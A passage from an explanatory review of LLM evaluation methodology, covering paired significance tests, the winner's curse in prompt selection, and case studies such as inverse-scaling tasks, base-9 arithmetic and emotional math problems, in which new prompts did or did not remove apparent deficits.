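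### Testing whether a gain could be chance

Even when the average score is stable, a new prompt usually changes some individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, and on 27% of the questions a model was right under some of the 12 prompts and wrong under others. A retest therefore gains some correct answers and loses others, and a small net gain may be luck.

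Suppose that a researcher runs 500 questions with two prompts, and the score rises from 50% to 55%:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 215 | 35 |
| Old prompt wrong | 60 | 190 |

The new prompt fixed 60 answers and broke 35. If the two prompts were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b fixed answers and c broken ones, the formula, as given in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), is:

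χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 6.58

A value at least this high would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more conservative version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. That gives 6.06, and p is still about 0.01.

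The other 405 questions don't enter the calculation, because questions on which both prompts succeed or both fail don't show which is better. An unpaired test treats the results as if the researcher had given each prompt its own random set of 500 questions, so that one set might have been easier. On the same figures, it gives p ≈ 0.11, and the researcher would wrongly dismiss the gain as possible luck. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, calls an unpaired test on such data "both invalid and less powerful".

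A paired test needs the number of answers the new prompt fixed and the number it broke, as well as the two scores. If the new prompt had fixed 160 answers and broken 135, the score would still have risen from 50% to 55%, but χ² would be only 2.12 and p about 0.15. Reporting both counts lets readers check the result.

The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions and the same proportions (12 answers fixed and 7 broken), p is about 0.25. A retest that finds no significant gain has often just used too few questions to detect a real one. Even a significant result can be imprecise. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gain runs from about 1 to 9 points.

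### Repeated answers in a study of syllogisms

McNemar's test assumes that the answers are independent of one another. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) shows how much can depend on this assumption. The study tested 14 models on whether conclusions followed from their premises. Average accuracy was 82.7% with a zero-shot prompt and 79.1% with four demonstrations.

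The pooled data contain 6,720 pairs of answers. In 786 of them, the model was right only with the zero-shot prompt, and in 546 it was right only with the few-shot prompt. With the more conservative formula, χ² is 42.88, and the probability of getting such a result by chance is below 1 in 10,000. On its face, this is very strong evidence that the demonstrations lowered accuracy.

The 6,720 answers came from only 40 syllogisms. The researchers wrote four versions of each, for example by replacing the nouns with invented words or switching the order of the premises. Each model answered all 160 versions at three temperature settings. If a demonstration misled a model about one syllogism, the same error could appear up to 12 times in the pooled data.

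If all 12 answers always changed together, the 786 and 546 changed answers would amount to only about 65 and 45 separate changes, and p would be about 0.06. The real answers were surely less closely linked, but models may also share errors, which this calculation doesn't account for.

Poddar and colleagues also ran tests that depend less on the pooled count, and the results were much weaker. A test on the average scores for each model and temperature gave p = 0.0165, which rose to just under 0.05 after correction for three comparisons. A similar test based on ranks gave p = 0.058 after correction, and a test of all four prompting styles together found no significant difference. These averages still count each model three times. The study therefore provides only modest evidence that demonstrations lower scores on syllogisms in general, and the researchers say the effects seem to depend on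 the model.

The chain-of-thought comparison also has a weakness. With the chain-of-thought prompt, 374 answers became correct and 389 became wrong, a negligible difference. But the prompt told models to think step by step and then respond with exactly one word, so many models may have written no reasoning. In that case, the comparison was between two sets of direct answers.

Researchers can allow for repeated answers in several ways. The simplest is to average all the answers to a question and its variants, and treat each question as one observation. Kamal and colleagues used a statistical model designed for repeated measurements of the same items. Ariel and colleagues calculated many of their margins of error by resampling whole models or whole questions.

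### Picking the best of several prompts

Chance has a larger effect when a researcher tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that even if several prompts are equally good, their scores on a limited set of questions will differ slightly, and the highest score will tend to come from a prompt that did well on those questions by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

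Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the bias. When all K prompts are equally good and any two of them disagree on a share q of the n questions, where one is right and the other wrong, the best score will exceed the prompts' true accuracy relative to the original prompt by an average of:

κ √(q / 2n)

Here κ is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for 4 prompts and 1.77 for 16. In the example with 500 questions, the two prompts disagreed on 95, so q is 0.19. If other prompts disagree about as often, chance alone produces these gains:

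| Questions | Best of 4 equally good prompts | Best of 16 equally good prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

A researcher who tries 16 new prompts on 100 questions should therefore expect the highest-scoring one to gain over 5 points even if none is better than the original. McNemar's test doesn't solve this problem by itself because, as Hu and Tang point out, its error rate is guaranteed only for a prompt chosen in advance and tested on fresh questions, not for one chosen because it scored highest.

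The bias can be much larger in practice when the set of questions is small and the search is long. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the model's accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

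Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated the effect of chance directly from their data. They compared an original prompt for detecting toxic comments with 36 alternatives, and judged each prompt by its accuracy on whichever of eight groups of comments it handled worst. The best alternative gained 1.9 points. They then drew thousands of random samples from the test comments and recalculated every prompt's gain on each sample. From each recalculated gain they subtracted the prompt's actual gain, which left only random variation, and they recorded the largest of the 36 results for each sample. These largest values averaged 2.7 points, so the best prompt had done no better than chance. Chance has an unusually large effect on this measure because each group contains only some of the comments. On another benchmark, the best prompt's gain passed the same test.

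The winner's curse complicates the rule that one success outweighs many failures. Suppose a model without the ability has an independent 5% chance of passing with each prompt. Over 16 prompts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. If the researcher initially thought it 50% likely that the model has the ability, at least one pass raises this only to 64%, even if a model with the ability would always pass. A pass with a single prompt chosen in advance would raise it to 95%.

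The researcher can avoid this problem by trying all the prompts on one set of questions, then comparing only the best one with the original on a second set that neither the researcher nor any optimization software has used. McNemar's test is valid again for this second comparison because the researcher chose the prompt beforehand.

This procedure needs more questions. If the researcher in the example split the 500 questions in half and the new prompt did as well as before on the second half, it would correct about 30 wrong answers and turn about 18 right ones wrong. The gain would still be 5 points, but p would rise to about 0.08. Hu and Tang likewise found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias but left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

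When fresh questions are scarce and there are only a few prompts, the researcher can use a stricter significance threshold instead. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons. Someone who tries one-shot, few-shot, zero-shot chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought prompts would need p below 0.0125, which the 60-to-35 result just meets. This guards against falsely claiming that the new prompt is better, but the best prompt's score is still likely to be too high.

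A confirmed gain may also apply only to the model the researcher used. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Google's Gemma 3 12B on the group that had originally scored worst. When they ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, none of the gains held, and two prompts made performance significantly worse. A retest of a second model therefore needs its own prompt search and fresh questions to confirm the result.

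## Case studies: poor results that a new prompt removed

Larger language models usually score higher than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that began in 2022, offered cash for tasks on which larger models score lower, a pattern called inverse scaling. When researchers changed the prompts, many of the poor results improved and some disappeared, even though a score that falls as models grow looks like a sign of a deep flaw rather than a bad prompt.

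### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which entrants submitted 99 tasks over two rounds. The organisers ran the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, some of them private so that entrants couldn't tailor questions to one model's quirks. Eleven tasks won third prizes. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, partly because the tasks didn't show clearly enough that failing them would matter in the real world.

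People find the tasks easy. Hired workers agreed with the answer key on at least 98% of the questions sampled from each one. McKenzie and colleagues sort the tasks by the likely cause of failure:

| Suspected cause | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text overrides the instruction | Memo Trap, Redefine, Resisting Correction, Prompt Injection | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" |
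| The model imitates human mistakes | Modus Tollens | Given that any pet of John's would be a dog, and that he has no dog, accept that he has no pet |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Negation QA, Pattern Matching Suppression, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Say which a beagle is not, a dog or a pigeon |
| Correct demonstrations suggest a wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | Judge a bad bet that happened to win, after ten examples in which only good bets won |

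### The same prompts on a larger model

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) reran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, in versions with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the largest version took about five times as much computation as training any model whose size the contest reported. They first kept the contest's prompts and scoring, which shows how much of the improvement came from size alone.

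On Repetitive Algebra, accuracy rose with each increase in model size. On six tasks, it fell and then recovered, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling: Pattern Matching Suppression, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Prompt Injection.

This tally makes the recovery look more complete than it was. The largest PaLM beat the smallest on only three of the eleven tasks (Repetitive Algebra, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs). Memo Trap counts as U-shaped, but its scores from the smallest model to the largest were 54.6%, 33.5%, 31.0% and 40.2%, so the largest model was still below the 50% expected from guessing. McKenzie and colleagues raise the same objection about Memo Trap, Negation QA and Resisting Correction.

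Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task whose answer is wrong for the real one. In the beagle question, the distractor is to say what a beagle is. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor, so it scores below chance, and a large enough model does the real task instead. They call this explanation speculative. If it is right, a demonstration whose answer fits only the real task should steer a model away from the distractor, and adding reasoning that explains the answer should have a stronger effect.

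### Adding one demonstration

To test this, Wei and colleagues used the contest's official one-shot prompts, which put a different, randomly chosen example before each question. Performance no longer got steadily worse with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. It stayed flat on Redefine, and on the other three it fell and then rose. The largest model gained 25 points on Redefine, 24 on Pattern Matching Suppression and 11 on Into the Unknown. The contest scored Prompt Injection by loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right continuation. The loss fell from 1.7 to 0.4, so the typical probability rose from about 18% to 67%.

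A model can still fail a task after a new prompt improves its scaling curve. With a demonstration, the largest PaLM scored 47.9% on Into the Unknown and 24.4% on Pattern Matching Suppression, both below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The choice of example also mattered. When Wei and colleagues used the same handwritten example for every question, accuracy on Pattern Matching Suppression still fell as models grew, and the largest model scored 0.2%.

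McKenzie and colleagues had also tried demonstrations, up to 72 per prompt, on models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The trend improved on four tasks, including Modus Tollens and Prompt Injection. On others, such as Redefine with DeepMind's Gopher, demonstrations raised scores at every model size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. On Sig Figs, where models must round to a given number of significant figures, demonstrations worsened the performance of every model tested. One-shot and few-shot prompts therefore removed some of the failures, but which ones they removed depended on the model.

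### Adding reasoning to the demonstration

Wei and colleagues next wrote a chain-of-thought demonstration for each task except Prompt Injection. Comparing it with the official one-shot prompts would have mixed two changes, since those used random examples. The fixed example served as the control, because it was the same demonstration with the reasoning removed. The scores below are for the largest PaLM, in percent:

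| Task | Original prompt | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with reasoning | Zero-shot chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | 40.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 89.0 | 35.3 |
| Memo Trap | 40.2 | 57.8 | 65.9 | 82.5 | 0.3 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | 0.1 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 52.2 | 13.2 |
| Into the Unknown | 36.7 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 83.4 | 39.0 |
| Redefine | 44.1 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 | 17.0 |
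| Modus Tollens | 76.0 | 50.5 | 78.4 | 99.9 | 95.4 |
| Sig Figs | 59.9 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 43.1 | 27.7 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 88.3 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 97.1 | 84.8 |
| Resisting Correction | 82.7 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 19.2 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 90.6 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 |

On Into the Unknown, the example alone brought the model roughly to chance, and adding reasoning to the example raised the score another 36 points. Reasoning added 27 points on Negation QA and 17 on Memo Trap. These are large gains on tasks on which larger models had seemed to do worse, and the control makes it unlikely that they came from a lucky choice of example. However, reasoning lowered the score by 30 points on Sig Figs and by 15 on Repetitive Algebra.

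The Modus Tollens result is less impressive than it looks because every correct answer in that dataset is "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would get full marks. The smallest PaLM scored 100% with the original prompt, though it was probably not the best of the four models at logic.

The scoring changed along with the prompt. For the original and one-shot prompts, Wei and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options, so a guess was right about half the time. For chain-of-thought prompts, they counted an answer only if the model wrote it after the words "So the answer is" and it matched exactly. This stricter rule probably didn't inflate the largest model's gains, but it affected the scaling curves because small models often failed to produce a usable answer. On Resisting Correction, the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 96.1% with the fixed example to 0.8% when the example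 included reasoning. A curve that starts that low will rise with model size almost regardless of how the larger models perform. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that Redefine became a case of positive scaling only because the smaller models got worse.

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts clearly improved scores on only two tasks, Modus Tollens and Pattern Matching Suppression. On Memo Trap, the largest model's score fell to 0.3%. On tasks where scores dropped, the models often wrote only blank lines after "Let's think step by step". PaLM was a base model, so it wouldn't necessarily start reasoning after that phrase. A researcher who had tried only this prompt might have concluded that written reasoning didn't help on Negation QA, where a single worked example brought the model's score to 89%.

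### Testing the distractor explanation on negation

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) measured the distractor and the real task separately for negation, which Wei and colleagues didn't do because the two might interact. Zhang's team built a larger version of the Negation QA task and ran 100 of its questions on four families of models. Larger models did worse in three of the four families with zero-shot prompts, but better in all four with few-shot chain-of-thought prompts.

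They then split the task into answering the original question, without the "not", and telling a negated question from the original. Accuracy at answering the original question rose steadily with model size, while accuracy at telling the two apart stayed low up to a certain size and then climbed quickly. Stronger prompts made that climb begin in smaller models.

A simple formula shows how the two parts can produce a U-shaped curve. Let a be the probability that a model answers the original question correctly, and u the probability that it takes account of the "not". On a negated question with two options, it is right if it knows the answer and registers the negation, or if it does neither:

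accuracy = u·a + (1 − u)(1 − a)

A small model with a = 0.5 scores 50% whatever u is. A medium-sized model with a = 0.8 and u = 0.1 scores 26%, and greater knowledge of beagles would lower its score further. A large model with a = 0.9 and u = 0.9 scores 82%. A prompt that raised the medium-sized model's u to 0.9 would lift its score to 74% without adding any knowledge. These values are illustrative, but they fit the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found.

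Their result is the best evidence for the distractor explanation, but it covers only one task. They chose the 100 questions from those whose original versions larger models answered better, so the pattern is easier to see and may be stronger than on a random set.

Asking for shorter answers sometimes improves results. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) covers 31 models and 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks. Small models beat large ones on 7.7% of the problems. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and shrank the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The paper attributes most of the large models' failures to over-reasoning. Scores on problems picked for poor results tend to rise somewhat on any rerun, so part of this gain could be chance unless the researchers also repeated the original prompt.

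### Nested sentences and the training that people received

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", even though the plural "cabinets" comes right before it and the clause is nested in a sentence about plural "keys". Linguists use such sentences to test whether a speaker or a model follows sentence structure rather than word order.

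In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, on nested sentences. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the right and wrong forms of the verb. When the inner noun and verb were adjacent, as in "the man holds", the models made almost no errors on that verb. When the researchers inserted three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", every model fell below chance in one condition, where a singular noun came between two plural ones. People had scored above chance on such sentences in an earlier experiment. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models had a shortcoming in processing nested structure.

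Millière and Rathkopf use the case to show how unequal test conditions can distort a comparison. The people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen therefore added a few example sentences to the prompt, as a rough equivalent of the people's preparation. With these examples, the models did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any people had been tested on.

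Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that Lampinen tested two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With two examples in the prompt, the smaller model at least matched people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the structures. Eight examples improved both models significantly. The two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had read, so it is hard to argue that the models got more help.

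One weakness of this case as a prompting retest is that the model changed along with the prompt. Lakretz and colleagues tested GPT-2, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, and Lampinen tested Chinchilla, so comparing the two studies doesn't show what examples would have done for GPT-2. The rise from two examples to eight is better evidence of the prompt's effect, since it occurred within the same models. The case still refutes the broad conclusion that transformers can't handle such sentences. Millière adds that people may also need some practice before they do well on the hardest ones.

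### Three worked examples for a base model

Jia and Mu's tests of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, come closer to a proper retest, because the model stayed the same. They wanted to compare the base model with its instruction-tuned version, and first checked whether the base model could do the tasks at all. Jia and Mu ran 50 questions from each of three benchmarks with a zero-shot prompt, then with a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt that had three worked examples:

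| Benchmark | Base model, zero-shot (%) | Base model, three worked examples (%) | Instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 76 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 16 | 70 | 74.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8 | 36 | 57.9 |

The gains are 20 to 54 points in the paper's text, but the smallest in its table is 26. With 50 questions per benchmark, each gain has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 18 points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. The base model scored 16% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably not answering in a form that the scoring program could read.

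Even after seeing the worked examples, the base model never produced the three or more distinct steps that Jia and Mu needed on GSM8K or MMLU. On BIG-Bench Hard, 22% of its outputs had them. Its MMLU score still rose by 54 points, which suggests that the examples helped mainly by showing what kind of answer to give, although some outputs may have contained shorter or less orderly reasoning. The retest failed for Jia and Mu's purposes because they were studying the steps, but it did show that the base model could answer exam questions.

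### Reading probabilities instead of asking

Researchers can test some abilities without asking the model a question, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a right and a wrong wording, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied".

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking the model questions. It tested six models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, with three wordings of each question. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the better result. The models' answers agreed less with the probabilities as the questions became less like plain next-word prediction. On grammar, models did better when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair together than when it asked about each one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such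 questions isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge.

The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's failures directly reflect its competence because extra time doesn't help it correct a slip, as it does for people. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities may contain knowledge that it can't use to answer a question, and that examples or written reasoning can correct its errors. But they tested only zero-shot prompts, so their results don't show how much of that gap a few examples would close.

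Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked which models lose most from a demanding test. They ran 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking with reading probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write the answer with having it choose from a list. In three of the four areas they measured the difference, which they call the demand gap, in log odds:

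gap = log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is accuracy on the less demanding test and p₂ is accuracy on the more demanding one. A model that scores 70% and 50% has a gap of 0.85, and one that scores 95% and 92% has a gap of 0.50. For word prediction, the comparison used the log probabilities of the correct word.

Models generally scored higher on the less demanding test, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number puzzles, but not for trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if it and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Larger models often preferred the tempting answer, $3, to the correct $1.50. For the Pythia models, though, the gap hardly changed with size in several areas. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, and its abilities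 showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

The grammar result is more convincing than the number-puzzle result. Both grammar tests have two options, so random guessing scores about 50% on each and produces no gap between them. On the puzzles, guessing works much better when the model picks from a list than when it has to write the answer, so even a model without the ability would show a gap. Lucky guesses may therefore account for some of the extra ability that the easier test seems to reveal in small models.

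Reading probabilities doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Lakretz and colleagues used that method on nested sentences, and their models still fell below chance.

### What the recovered results have in common

Several of these poor results were worse than guessing, which is odd for a model that lacks an ability. On Negation QA, where each question has two options, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.0%, so reversing its answers would have given 71%. The model was evidently processing the questions but answering different ones from those asked. A score clearly below chance is therefore a good reason to try another prompt, though it doesn't prove a hidden ability, because a lopsided answer key or a strict scoring rule can produce the same result.

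As in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, the new prompts contained too little to teach the skill. One example about a different animal doesn't explain what a beagle is, and two sample sentences can't teach English grammar.

Most of the models were base models. The same failures may be rarer in models trained to follow instructions, but McKenzie and colleagues found that this training made inverse scaling stronger on Resisting Correction, where a model has to copy a sentence with its mistakes intact. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown but scored below chance on Memo Trap. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, mostly kept or improved their scores on the prize tasks when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning lowered scores on other tasks, which the researchers designed themselves.

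## Case studies: poor results that new prompts did not remove

Some researchers look for deficits by giving a model a familiar and a changed version of a task, then checking whether a new prompt closes the gap between the scores. A gap that remains after this retest is stronger evidence of a deficit than a single score that stays low. Suppose a model gets 39% on a set of additions. The cause could be the wording of the prompt, a scoring program that misses correct answers, or a lack of skill. If the model gets 98% on similar additions with the same prompt template and scoring, the first two causes become much less likely, because either should have lowered both scores. A new prompt that only fixes such a fault should raise both scores, so any remaining gap must come from a difference between the two versions.

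That difference may not reflect the ability under test. The model may have misunderstood the change, or the changed version may simply be harder. A shrinking gap can also be misleading, because a model that already scores 98% on the familiar version has almost no room to improve there.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a rule in each of 11 tasks that language models do well. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. There, 27 + 35 = 63, because 7 and 5 make one nine with 3 left over. A model that understands carrying should do this about as well as ordinary addition. To check that the models understood the change, the researchers also asked them which number comes next in each base, and GPT-4 answered at least 90% of these questions correctly in every base.

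GPT-4 scored 100% in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9 with a plain zero-shot prompt. "Let's think step by step" raised the base-9 score to 38.6%. Wu and colleagues then added demonstrations that included reasoning:

| Demonstrations | Base 8 (%) | Base 9 (%) | Base 10 (%) | Base 11 (%) | Base 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
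| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, a gap of 38 points nearly disappeared after one demonstration. The instruction to think step by step had caused part of the gap, since GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 without it. A prompt can therefore also cause a gap if it works badly on only one of the two versions.

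In base 9, the gap fell from 60 points to 11.5. Going from 8 to 16 demonstrations raised the score by only 2.6 points, and Wu and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations are unlikely to close the gap. The evidence for this is weaker in bases 11 and 16, where doubling the demonstrations removed about a third of the remaining errors.

They acknowledge that base 9 might be harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average, but that would make base 8 harder still, and GPT-4 reached 99.9% there. They think a more likely explanation is that GPT-4 was trained on less base-9 arithmetic, as bases 8 and 16 are more common. The last 11 points therefore look like a real weakness of GPT-4. The other 48 are harder to interpret, because worked examples show how to carry at nine and so may have taught some of the procedure as well as bringing out an ability the model already had.

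Wu and colleagues tried demonstrations only on addition. They retested most of the other tasks by adding the "step by step" sentence, which sometimes widened the gap. When GPT-4 had to work out the coordinates of objects from compass directions, the sentence raised its score from 79% to 98% on a normal map but lowered it from 34% to 24% when the researchers rotated the directions by 90 degrees. GPT-4 could state the rotated directions perfectly, so it had understood the new rule but didn't apply it reliably.

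The researchers grant that a prompt that closes the gaps is "always a possibility", but they consider it unlikely because the gaps were so consistent across tasks. They conclude that general reasoning and memorised habits coexist in the models, since most scores on the changed tasks were above chance and models that did well on the familiar version of a task tended to do well on the changed one.

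### Mathematics problems in an emotional tone

Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, tried to change the tone of problems without changing their answers. They trained a model to rewrite 900 problems from GSM8K, MultiArith and the science questions of ARC-Challenge in six emotional styles, such as fear and disgust, while keeping every number and relationship. In one problem, a man called Elvis drives west for 5 hours and east for 8 hours at 18 mph, and the task is to find how far he is from home. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 54 miles. When the rewritten problem described the hours as "disgusting" and the speed as "pathetic", it answered 234, the total distance driven.

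These are the average scores of 12 open models on GSM8K:

| Prompt | Original problems (%) | Emotional versions (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | 78.6 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 80.9 | 76.7 | 4.2 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 74.9 | 70.4 | 4.5 |

The choice of prompt changed scores on the original problems by up to 6 points, but changed the gap between the original and emotional versions by less than 1 point. With few-shot chain-of-thought prompts, the emotional versions lowered accuracy in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Mistral Small 24B, which scored 3 points higher on the emotional MultiArith problems. Some of the drops were tiny, and the results aren't independent because all the models answered the same questions. Even so, it would be hard to attribute such a consistent pattern to chance.

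Several controls suggest that the drop comes from tone rather than from rewording in general. Neutral paraphrases of similar length raised or lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Rewriting the problems in archaic or bureaucratic English did not lower accuracy for the two models that Dokme and colleagues tested this way. Telling models to ignore emotional language reduced the drop for two of eight models and increased it for five.

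Rewriting the emotional problems in a neutral tone did help, even though the model that rewrote them had never seen the originals. The open models' average on GSM8K rose from 73.5% to 77.4% with the plain prompt, close to the 78.6% they scored on the original problems. So the models could do most of the arithmetic but had trouble extracting it from emotional text. A researcher who saw only the failed few-shot retest might have wrongly concluded that the models were bad at mathematics.

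Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning that the checks missed. In one published example, a player scores 16 points in one round and 33 in the next, then loses 48. The sad version describes "a brief surge to 33 points", which a reader could take as a running total of 33. People and another language model checked for such changes, so they are probably rare, but even rare changes could matter when the score gap is only a few points.

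The strongest models, GPT-5.4 and o3, lost only 1 to 3 points on GSM8K, and neutral rewriting did not clearly restore GPT-5.4's score. Dokme and colleagues ran the few-shot test only on the 12 open models, so it is unknown whether worked examples would remove the small drop in GPT-5.4 and o3.

### Images of metals and other materials

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* Their benchmark, MatCha, has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images such as electron micrographs of metals. Doctoral researchers in the field answered 88.9% correctly. GPT-4o, the best model with a zero-shot prompt, answered 59.1% correctly.

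Lai and colleagues retested 15 models with 2 to 16 demonstrations and with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The results differed most on the 506 questions that they had made from existing collections of labelled images. The scores below are for those questions, on which people again scored 88.9%:

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | 2 examples (%) | 8 examples (%) | 16 examples (%) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) |
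|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 52.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6 | 42.7 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.7 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.7 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 45.3 |

Sixteen examples in the prompt closed more than half of GPT-4o's gap to the human experts on these questions, so the results don't support Lai and colleagues' conclusion that simple prompting can't overcome "fundamental gaps" in the models' domain knowledge and visual perception. In naming the structure of a titanium alloy, GPT-4o's score rose from 60.3% to 89.1%, compared with 94.8% for people. The examples may have taught GPT-4o what each structure looks like, rather than bringing out knowledge it already had. But a model can't learn to sort images from 16 examples unless it can see the differences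 between them, so poor perception can't have been the main obstacle on that task.

GPT-4o improved less at identifying the components of steel, from 39.8% to 54.4%, while people scored 81.6%. The Gemini and Qwen models gained little or nothing from any of the prompts. Their results are better evidence of a deficit, although long prompts with many images may themselves cause failures. When given eight examples, three of the smaller models produced no valid answers.

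Claude's score fell with two examples but rose by 28 points with eight, so someone who had tried only two would have concluded that demonstrations hurt it. The researchers drew the examples at random, and two images can't cover all three alloy structures.

The conclusion has more support on the other 994 questions, which GPT-4o wrote from figures in published papers. GPT-4o scored 62.6% on them zero-shot and 65.2% with 16 examples, far below the human score of 88.9%. But the size of that gap is doubtful, because GPT-4o's reported zero-shot scores on the four groups of questions in this set range from 66.5% to 85.6%, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the groups by size gives about 72.5%, which would shrink the zero-shot gap from 26 points to 16.

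The chain-of-thought retest was also weak. Lai and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt that had already told models to answer directly and without explanation. They didn't try examples that included reasoning. They also asked GPT-4o to classify 100 of its own errors, and it attributed 71 to missing knowledge of materials. A model's diagnosis of its own mistakes is weak evidence, but missing facts would explain why neither kind of prompt helped much on these questions.

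### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such analogies zero-shot about as well as people, or better, and took this as evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy.

Critics replied that GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences from its training. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), changed the problems to be less like anything the model was likely to have read. Lewis and Mitchell then tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scrambled alphabets. The models' accuracy fell sharply, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogical ability was less general than people's.

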